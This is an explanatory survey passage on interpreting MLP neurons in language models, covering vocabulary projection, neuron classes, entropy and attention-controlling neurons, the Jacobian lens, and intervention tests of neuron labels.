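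This revises the 2022 conclusion by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers work mainly by promotion. They studied the ten most influential neurons in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, these neurons raised that token's score by 1.3 on average. When a layer pushed the leading token out of first place, its top ten neurons still raised that token's score by 0.1 on average, so other tokens' scores presumably rose faster. In WikiLM, both averages were close to zero. Promotion and suppression both seem to matter, with suppression concentrated at the very end of the network.

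Suppression neurons also show how the two kinds of description can differ. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to fire just before a year. They guess that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several of them together correct the model's estimate. The label "a year comes next" would describe the activations well, but someone who increased the neuron's activation to get more years would get fewer.

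When Gerstner and Schütze applied the same types to OLMo-7B, 349,521 of its 352,256 neurons fitted none of them. They used strict cutoffs and fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, so more neurons would fit a type under looser cutoffs. They also had to adapt the method, because in a gated model the sign of the skew distinguishes prediction from suppression only if the sign of the activation is also known.

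### Comparing the reading weights with the output vector

Gerstner and Schütze's own classification covers every neuron. It uses the cosines described earlier between a gated neuron's output vector and its two sets of reading weights, and counts anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly zero. The sign of cos(w_gate, w_out) is arbitrary, so only its size counts. This gives six classes, with the following numbers of neurons in OLMo-7B:

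| Class | cos(w_up, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Typical effect | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens what it detects | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens it if a separate gate condition holds | 122,347 |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens what it detects | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens it if a separate gate condition holds | 12,483 |
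| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 | adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on w_up | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | near 0 | below 0.5 | adds a direction it doesn't read | 192,377 |

Conditional enrichment neurons make up over a third of the neurons and produce the positive cosines in early-middle layers mentioned earlier. The shift toward depletion in the last layers may not hold for older designs. Gerstner and Schütze point out that in GPT-2, whose neurons aren't gated, the depletion type mostly appears in earlier layers. A rule such as "late neurons weaken what they detect" therefore can't be assumed to hold for a model with another kind of MLP.

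The term "conditional" is also loose, because a neuron can use w_gate and w_up to check for the same concept in two ways, even when the two vectors are at right angles. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It is possible because two vectors at right angles can each have a cosine of about 0.7 with a third, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do with (1, 1). In neuron 9766 in layer 28, for example, both sets of reading weights respond to a prediction of "well", and the neuron then strengthens that prediction. Its strongest activation in 20 million tokens was on "Oh", where the text continued ", well".

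The output vector of neuron 10900 in layer 29 shows only that the neuron promotes "these". Its reading weights make it respond to predictions like "today" and "nowadays" when "these" is absent, and it activates most strongly at the end of a sentence about how social media tools come and go. The neuron seems to promote "these" as the start of "these days", an alternative to those predictions.

Sometimes explaining a neuron's effect requires looking at the training text as well as the weights. Neuron 10972 in layer 30 promotes "when" at negative activations. Many of its largest negative activations are on "at" where the next word should be "once", so it promotes the ungrammatical "at when". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the model was trained on text in which paraphrasing software had replaced "once" with "when".

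These case studies were chosen for their unusually clear projections, and all come from the last few layers. The classes describe geometry, and a high cosine doesn't mean the input and output concepts are identical. For example, a neuron that detects "Ireland" and adds "Dublin" could count as enrichment.

### Decoding the reading weights and clamping the neuron

In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) also used the unembedding, but applied it to reading weights (w_up) instead of output vectors. The method takes under 10 seconds for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. To find the neuron for a word, Davies compared the word's decoded probability with the average for the neuron's top 100 tokens. The clearest match for "dog" was neuron 1,442 in layer 26, which also decodes to "puppy" and to words for dog in other languages. For "California" it was neuron 313 in the last layer, which also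 decodes to "Sacramento" and "LA".

The decoded words come from the reading weights, so they are only a guess about the neuron's effect. Davies tested this guess by clamping the neuron at a range of fixed values. After "My favourite animal is", strong positive values raised the probability of "dog" above 0.9, and strong negative values reduced it to zero. In the chat-tuned version of the model, clamping the neuron at 145 made every answer to "What is your favourite animal?" about dogs. The sign was reversed for "California", whose probability after "I live in" approached 1 only at strongly negative values.

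Davies calls this curious and doesn't explain it, but the cosines suggest a reason. If the "California" neuron is a depletion neuron, as neurons in the last layers often are, it subtracts California when it detects California, and forcing its activation negative adds California back. Someone who relied on the decoded reading weights and increased the neuron's activation would have got the wrong result.

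Davies clamped only a handful of neurons, chosen because their weights singled out a word, and used values as extreme as ±500. We therefore can't use these results to estimate how often a decoded word predicts a neuron's effect. Some words also lack a neuron of their own. A search for "Dumbledore" found a "wizard" neuron, and clamping it made the model talk about wizards but never about Dumbledore. The top decoded token was the same in the base and chat-tuned models for 75.4% of neurons, so the decoded words are fairly stable under fine-tuning.

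### Splitting one neuron into several channels

A neuron with an unreadable token list may still be a sum of several readable parts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that searches for these parts, called vocabulary channels. The method builds on the observation that neurons known to encode a single concept have high kurtosis. In OLMo-7B, the median neuron of this kind had higher kurtosis than 95% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

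ROTATE takes one weight vector w and works as follows:

1. Pick a random reflection R and apply it to w, which gives a vector v of the same length.
2. Project v onto the vocabulary to get scores z, then adjust R by gradient descent to minimize −λ · log(1 + kurtosis(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w).
3. Save v as a channel, and mask the tokens with the most extreme scores so that the next search can't find them again.
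4. Repeat, 50 times in the main experiments.

The kurtosis term favors vectors that affect only a few tokens. The cosine term keeps v close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the masking, nearly every search finds the same channel. The method requires no text, but it is much slower than a plain projection, taking about 6.7 GPU-hours for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

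Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it activates positively on code and formal text about plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". The channels of its output vector add information about its effect, suggesting that positive activations promote "negative", "positive", dashes and closing brackets, while negative ones promote "wasn't", "didn't", "until" and "wait".

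Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of w_gate by having a language model describe each one, partly from texts that activate it. The model then wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the matching sentences. In layer 18 of Llama, 71% passed, compared with 49% for the better of two methods based on SAE features and 25% for random descriptions. In Gemma, only 46–47% passed. Both this test and the paper's headline comparison evaluate descriptions of what activates a neuron, not of its effect on the output. In the headline comparison, a judge model was given a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. ROTATE won 63–69% of comparisons against the Transluce labels of Choi and colleagues on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation.

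The output-side test was less direct. Avrahamy and colleagues scaled the output vector up 400 times and inserted it at the start of the model in place of a word, with a prompt that encouraged the model to repeat whatever it received. Removing one channel from the vector reduced that channel's tokens in the generated text by 87–90%, while removing a different channel increased them by 14–24%. This is decent evidence that the channels are separate parts of the vector, but weaker evidence about the neuron's effect in its own layer, where it always adds all of its channels at once and at a much smaller scale.

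In a sample of gate weights, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the plain projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that ROTATE finds concepts a plain projection misses. That makes sense for weights that read the input, because an input can match one channel and not the others. But if output vectors behave the same way, the neuron as a whole has almost no direct effect on the typical channel token.

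### Early layers

Vocabulary projection leaves out any layers after the neuron, so it is less reliable for neurons in earlier layers. In *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, the neurons whose output vectors align strongly with some token are mostly in the later layers. Avrahamy and colleagues found that kurtosis started near zero in an untrained OLMo-2 model, rose early in training and became concentrated in the middle and final layers.

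The annotations by Geva and colleagues need not contradict this, even though the students recognized concepts in every layer of both models, because recognizing a concept is a weaker result than predicting an effect. A low-layer vector with a list of drinks may add the information that the text is about drinks, for later layers to use, without making the model predict a drink as the next word.

For some early neurons, the unembedding may be the wrong matrix to use. OLMo-7B has a separate input embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and Gerstner and Schütze tried both matrices on neurons in layer 4. For one neuron that fires on "Ireland", the unembedding places "UK" and "London" at the negative end of the output vector, while the input embedding places "Ireland" among the top tokens of all three weight vectors. These were quick checks on neurons that happened to look interesting, but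 they suggest that some early output vectors relate more to the current word than to the next one.

### Entropy neurons

Even in the last layer, a neuron can have a large effect that doesn't show up in its token list at all. Gurnee and colleagues found the first clear case, neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It had some of the largest weights in the model, although training penalizes large weights. Yet its projection had the lowest variance of any neuron, as in the bottom row of the table of types above, so it hardly favored any token over another.

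The explanation lies in the normalization. Leaving out the learned constants, the last step of the model is

logits = W_U · (x + a × w_out) / s

where s measures the size of the vector in parentheses. If W_U · w_out is close to zero, the neuron drops out of the numerator. It still makes the vector longer, so s grows and every logit shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. An entropy neuron then adds a vector as long as the residual stream, at right angles to it and in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The total length grows by a factor of √2, so the logits fall to 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and the probabilities become 77%, 19% and 5%. The ranking hasn't changed, but the model is less confident. Vocabulary projection would give this neuron a score of zero for all three tokens.

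Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on GPT-2 Small in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, both with s free to change (the total effect) and with s held at its original value (the direct effect). The two effects hardly differed for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

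GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no influence on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely in the space spanned by those directions. They also found neurons of the same kind in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B.

One of the strongest, neuron 2378 in the last layer, seems to work as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The researchers gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, during which it predicts each next word with high confidence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its earlier average during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70%. An output-side description such as "makes the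 model less confident" would be accurate and useful, but it could not be worked out from a list of tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues describe another type, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token according to how common it is. Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies of its training text, because the model on average overpredicts common tokens. Here the projection correctly shows which tokens go up and down, but whether the predictions move toward or away from the training frequencies also depends on what the model was predicting before the neuron fired.

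### Neurons that act on attention

Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing what a later layer does. An attention head often gives nearly all of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which effectively switches the head off because it copies very little from there. In GPT-2 medium, the median head copies 19.4 times less from the marker than from an average token.

To find neurons that control this switch, Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the direction that makes a given head attend to the marker. The best match for one head in layer 5 was neuron 3594 in layer 4. When they removed the neuron's positive activations from that head's input, the head paid less attention to the marker and its output grew, so the neuron normally helps turn the head off.

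Vocabulary projection would still produce a list of top 30 tokens for this neuron, and an explainer model would probably write an explanation of it. Finding the neuron's actual effect from the weights requires multiplying its output vector by the attention head's matrices instead of the unembedding. This works when there is one known head to check. A neuron in a low layer can act through hundreds of heads and many thousands of later neurons, so the Jacobian lens estimates their combined response from runs on real text.

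## Reading a neuron's effect through the later layers

Vocabulary projection treats a neuron's output vector as if it went straight to the unembedding. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic instead estimate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer carries through to the end of the model, averaged over many texts. They built this method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, to read the whole residual stream of Claude models, but it can also read a neuron's output vector, which is in the same space.

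### How the lens works

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry is the amount by which one number in the final residual stream changes when one number in the stream at an earlier layer changes slightly. The lens averages these tables:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

h_ℓ,t is the stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. E is the average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. This gives one square matrix per layer. To read a neuron in layer ℓ, put its output vector through that matrix and then through the usual last steps:

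scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ · w_out)

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives plain vocabulary projection. In the last layer, the two methods rank tokens identically because no layers come after the neuron.

The lens also counts effects on later positions. A neuron that fires on one word can, through attention, change the model's choice of word a paragraph later, and vocabulary projection can't show this. But a high score for a token doesn't show whether the neuron makes that token more likely at the current position or at a later one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried a version that counts only the current position, and their qualitative results held up.

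*J-Space* (2026), a walk-through on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares plain projection with the J-lens on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in a Gemma model with 34 layers. With plain projection, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 legs to 6, so the model was using that direction to produce its answer.

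An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. If "spider" in the stream usually precedes "eight" in the output, the map can learn to translate "spider" into "eight". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate step for this reason. A derivative instead measures what would change if the stream contained slightly more "spider", which is closer to what an output-side description needs.

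### What the average hides

A hypothetical neuron in a middle layer adds a direction that represents Ireland. The table shows its effect on four tokens, per unit of activation, in four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Share of prompts | "Ireland" | "Dublin" | "Irish" | "British" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about capitals | 10% | 0 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions about languages | 10% | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
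| Politics | 40% | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Sport | 40% | +1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

A lens that averages over texts ranks "Ireland" first, which is a good description of what the neuron adds. But it doesn't predict the neuron's effect well on a question about capitals, where the neuron promotes only "Dublin". The neuron also raises or lowers "British" in 80% of the texts, but these effects cancel in the average, so "British" doesn't appear in the lens's output.

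Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average because they want directions that make a concept available in general, rather than ones that happen to matter in a single prompt. Their swaps show that such a direction can serve several purposes. *J-Space* reports that the same swap of France for China changed the answers about a capital, a language and a continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across all such tests, however, a swap at ordinary strength produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101.

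The lens doesn't help with entropy neurons, which make the model less confident by lengthening the final vector. Their effect occurs at the final normalization, and the lens's Jacobian stops just before that step. The lens may also miss much of the effect of neurons that switch attention heads off. That effect depends on what the head would otherwise have copied, which differs from text to text, so much of it may cancel in the average.

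The derivative describes the effect of small changes. It's reasonable to treat one neuron's contribution at its ordinary activation as small, since it is one of a great many, but not a steering vector with a larger norm than the residual stream.

### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, use the J-lens to interpret neurons by what they add. Their opening example is the layer 28 neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described earlier. It adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automatic label doesn't include the name.

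The sign of the activation determines whether the neuron raises or lowers the score of "John". As an invented example, suppose that on the Gospel prompt the neuron's gate product is 3 and its up product is −2. SiLU(3) is 2.86, so the activation is −5.7. If one unit of the output vector lowers the score of "John" by 0.5, the neuron raises it by about 2.9. With the same up product, the activation is positive only if the gate product is negative. At a gate product of −1, SiLU gives −0.27 and the activation is only 0.5. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its large activations raise the score of "John".

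The neuron fires on both hacking tools and scripture, which have no topic in common, so a label covering both would look arbitrary. Its effect on the output is easier to describe, because in both cases the next name is John and the neuron helps the model predict it. Shone and Dunlap argue that unrelated inputs may just be different situations that call for the same output, against the long-standing objection that neurons fire on too many unrelated things to be meaningful.

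The argument holds for this neuron, but it proves less about input-side descriptions than it might seem to.

"Places where the next word is John" would be an accurate label of that kind. An explainer model can miss it because the pipeline marks the tokens on which the neuron fires, while the passages have the following token in common. This example is also easy to describe by its output. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the J-lens and plain projection agree closely in the last several layers, so plain projection would probably have found "John" as well.

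### One concept at a time

A single example can't show how common such neurons are, so Shone and Dunlap sampled cases and counted how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They put the figure at about 1% or less.

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron whose vector contained both "John" and "purple" would add both at once whenever it fired, pushing the output slightly toward "purple" even in a sentence about the Gospels. Such a neuron would be incoherent in its outputs as well as its inputs. The count suggests that this is rare, and that firing on unrelated inputs is mostly a different phenomenon.

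The other 99% of cases, where a neuron doesn't add two unrelated concepts, aren't necessarily clean, because they can include neurons that add nothing readable. Most of the 20 neurons in the vocabulary-alignment post on Llama-3.2-1B had unreadable token lists, at least under plain projection.

The result also seems to conflict with ROTATE, which finds dozens of vocabulary channels in a single weight vector, but most of those channels may be too weak to amount to a second concept in the output.

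Tigges and colleagues found something similar by tracing circuits in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They looked at which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons it affects, then grouped its firings into "modes" by the role it played. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, meaning they had several unrelated roles, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

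A neuron with a fixed output vector can still have different effects in different contexts, because later neurons can use the same vector differently. An averaged lens would mostly show the common use.

### Moving an output vector to another layer

The J-lens has a separate matrix for every layer. This would be unnecessary if all layers wrote a given concept in the same direction, but earlier research suggested that they don't. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them.

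If this holds up, output-side labels become more useful, because a researcher could take the direction for "John" and search many layers for neurons that write it without translating between layers first. It also suggests that plain vocabulary projection works better in the middle layers than researchers tend to assume. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree. They found plain projection quite useful in practice and able to recover much of the same structure, but less reliable in earlier layers.

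Any such test has to rule out the possibility that the vector's direct effect on the logits explains the result. A vector added at any layer stays in the residual stream until the end unless a later layer removes it, so its direct effect is about the same whichever layer it is added at. Adding it at two different layers could therefore produce matching effects on the output even if the layers in between responded to it quite differently.

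### Facts spread over many neurons

Third, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons and still readable.

When a model recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel, some neurons might add "John" directly while others add "apostle" or "disciple", which later layers can also use to produce "John". Switching off one of these neurons would leave the others in place, so someone who relied on the output-side label "adds John" to remove the fact with a single ablation would fail, even though the label is correct.

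However, the standard "related to the fact" is fairly easy to meet. Many neurons that fire on a sentence about the Gospels will have something to do with religion, whether or not they help produce the answer. The natural comparison is with neurons that are just as active on the prompt but make no difference when removed. Without that comparison, relatedness is decent evidence that the group is intelligible, but weak evidence about any one neuron's role.

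In inneratom-ai's ablation tests, the number of neurons that a Gemma 3 model had to keep on each token grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. These figures are for prediction in general, not single facts, but they suggest that a complete explanation made of readable neurons could still be far too long for anyone to read.

### A lens made of single tokens

Every direction in the J-lens belongs to one token in the vocabulary, so the lens favors single-word readings. "John" is a convenient case for the lens because the cracking program and the evangelist share little besides that string, yet both appear as the same output. A neuron that added "bank" for both rivers and money would also look coherent. Treating the two senses as one concept is fine for predicting the next token but less suitable for claims about meaning.

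No single direction represents a concept that needs several tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge this and describe extensions for longer words and phrases.

How informative a reading is also depends on the neuron's layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are informative from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. If the same proportions held in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, readings would be noisy for neurons in about the first 12 layers, more than a third of the total. Beyond the upper limit, readings collapse into the model's next token, which is a drawback for studying hidden reasoning but not for describing a neuron's effect on the output.

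### How much of the model's activity the lens covers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to rebuild the residual stream from a small number of lens directions, typically no more than 25 at a time. They call the set of vectors that can be built this way the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. *J-Space* points out that this share of variance is not a share of the model's dimensions and doesn't translate directly into information. The measurement was on whole activations in Claude, so it also doesn't show what fraction of neurons the lens works for. The lens will produce a ranked list for any output vector, but if the vector lies almost entirely outside the J-space, the list would describe only a minor part of what the neuron adds.

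The small part of a concept's vector that lies in the J-space has a large influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and the researchers swapped the item's representation for another item's before Claude answered. They split each concept's vector into the part inside the J-space, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

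But reporting a concept is only one way of using it. In another experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So a neuron that the J-lens labels "French" might change what a model says about a language without changing the language it writes in. A neuron that does control the language of the text might have no clear J-lens reading.

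In a forum comment, Viswanath briefly describes a related test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When he injected only the part of a concept outside the J-space, the model produced text denying that it had noticed anything, but the injected part still had causal effects. This informal report is consistent with the Spanish result.

Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the paper, and much of the discussion was about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a global workspace in the brain, regard the J-space as strong evidence that some information in the model is broadly available for flexible use. The commentary by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, is more relevant to neuron labels. He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, has since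 released fitted lenses for 36 open models. Its developers noticed that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models, and that they had to intervene on fewer layers to get the intended result.

The fitted matrix itself contains errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt an average that weights all positions equally. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The method also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so rereading a neuron with it takes a single multiplication. If the neuron's label changes under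 the new matrix, the original label was probably unreliable.

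## Testing activation-based labels by intervening on the model

Most tests of neuron labels only compare them with more activations. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that scored descriptions by simulation and three that scored them by intervening on the model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in both ways. They measured how well the labels predict when a neuron fires, then intervened on the neurons to see whether the model uses them in later computation to represent the concepts in their labels.

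### Precision and recall of the best labels

Huang and colleagues started with the labels that should have been the most reliable. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and took each label to mean that the neuron fires on every string that fits the label and on no others.

Testing such a rule requires two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence using each. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fit the label. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

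Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about a third of the strings that fit a label didn't activate its neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron didn't fit its label. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was zero when labels were assigned to random neurons, so the labels contain information about their neurons.

Some of the errors had a pattern. The neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and it tended not to fire on days that didn't come after "on", so it apparently responds partly to that word. Another neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that "a negligible impact" became "a drastic impact", the neuron fired about as strongly as before. They inspected 100 labels that left out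 some activating strings, and at least six of these left out opposites of what the label described.

The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 wrote the labels from each neuron's strongest activations. Recall would probably improve with a higher threshold. The labels may be more accurate for strong activations than they were in this test.

Another test trained a linear probe to combine the activations of groups of neurons with similar labels. With 16 neurons the F1 score reached 0.73, but a probe trained on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of the accuracy at that size comes from the probe.

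### How a half-wrong label can get a perfect score

All 300 labels had simulation scores of 0.8 or more, which is compatible with an average F1 of 0.56. Huang and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001", so half of its label is wrong.

The five top-activating excerpts all contain "2000", where the label correctly predicts firing. The mistake about "2001" can lower the score only if that year turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of this is

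1 − (1 − p)^5 ≈ 5p

If p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, a simulator that makes no other mistakes gives the label a perfect score. A test that draws half its examples from each year would immediately show a precision of 0.5.

The real chance is probably somewhat higher than 5p, because the top excerpts could also expose the mistake: a passage that mentions 2000 is more likely than a random one to mention 2001. But the argument holds whenever the wrong part of a label is rare in the corpus and seldom appears near the correct part.

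### Swapping activations between two prompts

Even a label with perfect precision and recall would only show that the neuron encodes a concept. To find out whether the model uses the neuron to carry that concept, Huang and colleagues turned to interchange interventions. They explain the method with the prompt "The year after Y is", for a neuron labelled "years":

1. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is". The model answers 2024.
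2. Run it on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation on "2000". The model answers 2001.
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation on "2023" with the recorded one. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. Look at the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that decides this task.

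Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the swap works:

IIA = share of pairs (b, s) where answer(b with a set to a(s)) = answer(s)

Here b is the base prompt, s is the source prompt, and a(s) is the activation of the neuron or group of neurons on the source prompt. The model must solve the task on every prompt before the swap, because otherwise a wrong answer after the swap could be an ordinary mistake.

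The year prompt is only the paper's illustration. The experiment used 12 tasks, two for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. Labels about these concepts make up 27% of the GPT-2 XL labels, or about 80,000. One location task was "The capital of Canada is", where a successful swap from a prompt about another country would make the model name that country's capital. A verb task was "They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also", where the model should continue with "played". Each task used at least 30 different words or phrases, randomly paired into 256 tests.

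The researchers swapped activations at the concept's token (such as "Canada") in the first 24 layers and at the prompt's last token in the later layers.

### Labels chose neurons about as well as chance

The next step was to choose which neurons to swap. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them:

- by how strongly OpenAI's labels and their scores tied the neuron to the concept;
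- by activation, favoring neurons that fired on the concept's tokens in the test prompts and little on other tokens;
- at random.

The neurons chosen by activation had by far the largest effect. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, so the labels would usually be little help in deciding which weights to edit. The exception was numbers, where the neurons chosen by label had more effect than the random ones but far less than those chosen by activation.

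Swapping all of a layer's neurons affected the output on every task, most strongly in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, swapping had an effect only when it covered several consecutive layers together. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still 1,280 neurons. The researchers found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way.

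Despite this failure, activations are some guide to what a neuron does, since ranking neurons by activation alone found ones that mattered. GPT-4 also worked from activations, so some useful information must have been lost between the recordings and the labels. A better way of writing labels might recover part of it.

It is harder to tell how much, because the two rankings used different evidence. The activation ranking came from the same prompts used in the test, whereas GPT-4 wrote its labels from a handful of general web excerpts per neuron. Labels about a given concept are also scarce. Only 4% are about locations, so a selection much larger than that has to include neurons whose labels don't mention places, and the ranking then hardly tests whether the labels are accurate.

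Activation also doesn't always identify the most important individual unit. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) ranked units in five newer models by the damage from removing them and by how well their activations predicted the kind of prompt. The two rankings shared a top unit in only one model. These units were single dimensions of an attention head's output, not MLP neurons, and a ranking with the wrong unit in first place can still select a good group. Still, it would be risky to assume that the neuron most correlated with a concept is the one to edit.

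### What a failed swap can mean

IIA counts only complete changes of answer, so it misses small contributions. Suppose that after "The year after 2023 is", the model's logit for "2024" is 6 higher than its logit for "2001", and that each of 1,000 neurons carries a little of the information about the year, so that swapping one of them reduces this lead by 0.01. A single swap leaves a lead of 5.99, so the answer is still 2024, and each neuron has an IIA of zero when tested alone. It takes more than 600 swaps to change the answer to 2001.

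A neuron can also fail a swap test when its label is accurate. In these tests, the base and source prompts both contained the labelled concept, such as two different countries. A neuron that fires equally on every country would therefore fail, just as the invented "years" neuron would.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports real neurons that behave like this. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capitals, and Yavuz picked the 12 neurons that did the most damage when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, compared with about 0% for 12 random neurons. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and differed between questions by only about 0.12. Ablation alone would have made these look like neurons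 for capitals. The model does need them to answer, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Simba's villain, Scar. He asked three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters the full question while setting 12 selected neurons to the activations they had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) above the correct one. Random neurons never had this effect. He tested every subset of each group of 12, and in 8 of the 28 cases one neuron was enough.

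So single neurons can change an answer in a predictable direction, contrary to what the 2023 tests suggested, and Arora and colleagues have found small groups that carry the intermediate step in questions about state capitals. This doesn't validate the labels, because Yavuz chose his neurons by their measured effect and didn't use descriptions. Some of the effect is also disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question still reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 85–92% in the median case. But activations from the matching first step also raised the score of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 logits, which disruption of the correct answer alone wouldn't explain.

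In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so finding a subset that changes the answer doesn't show that the model stores the information only there.

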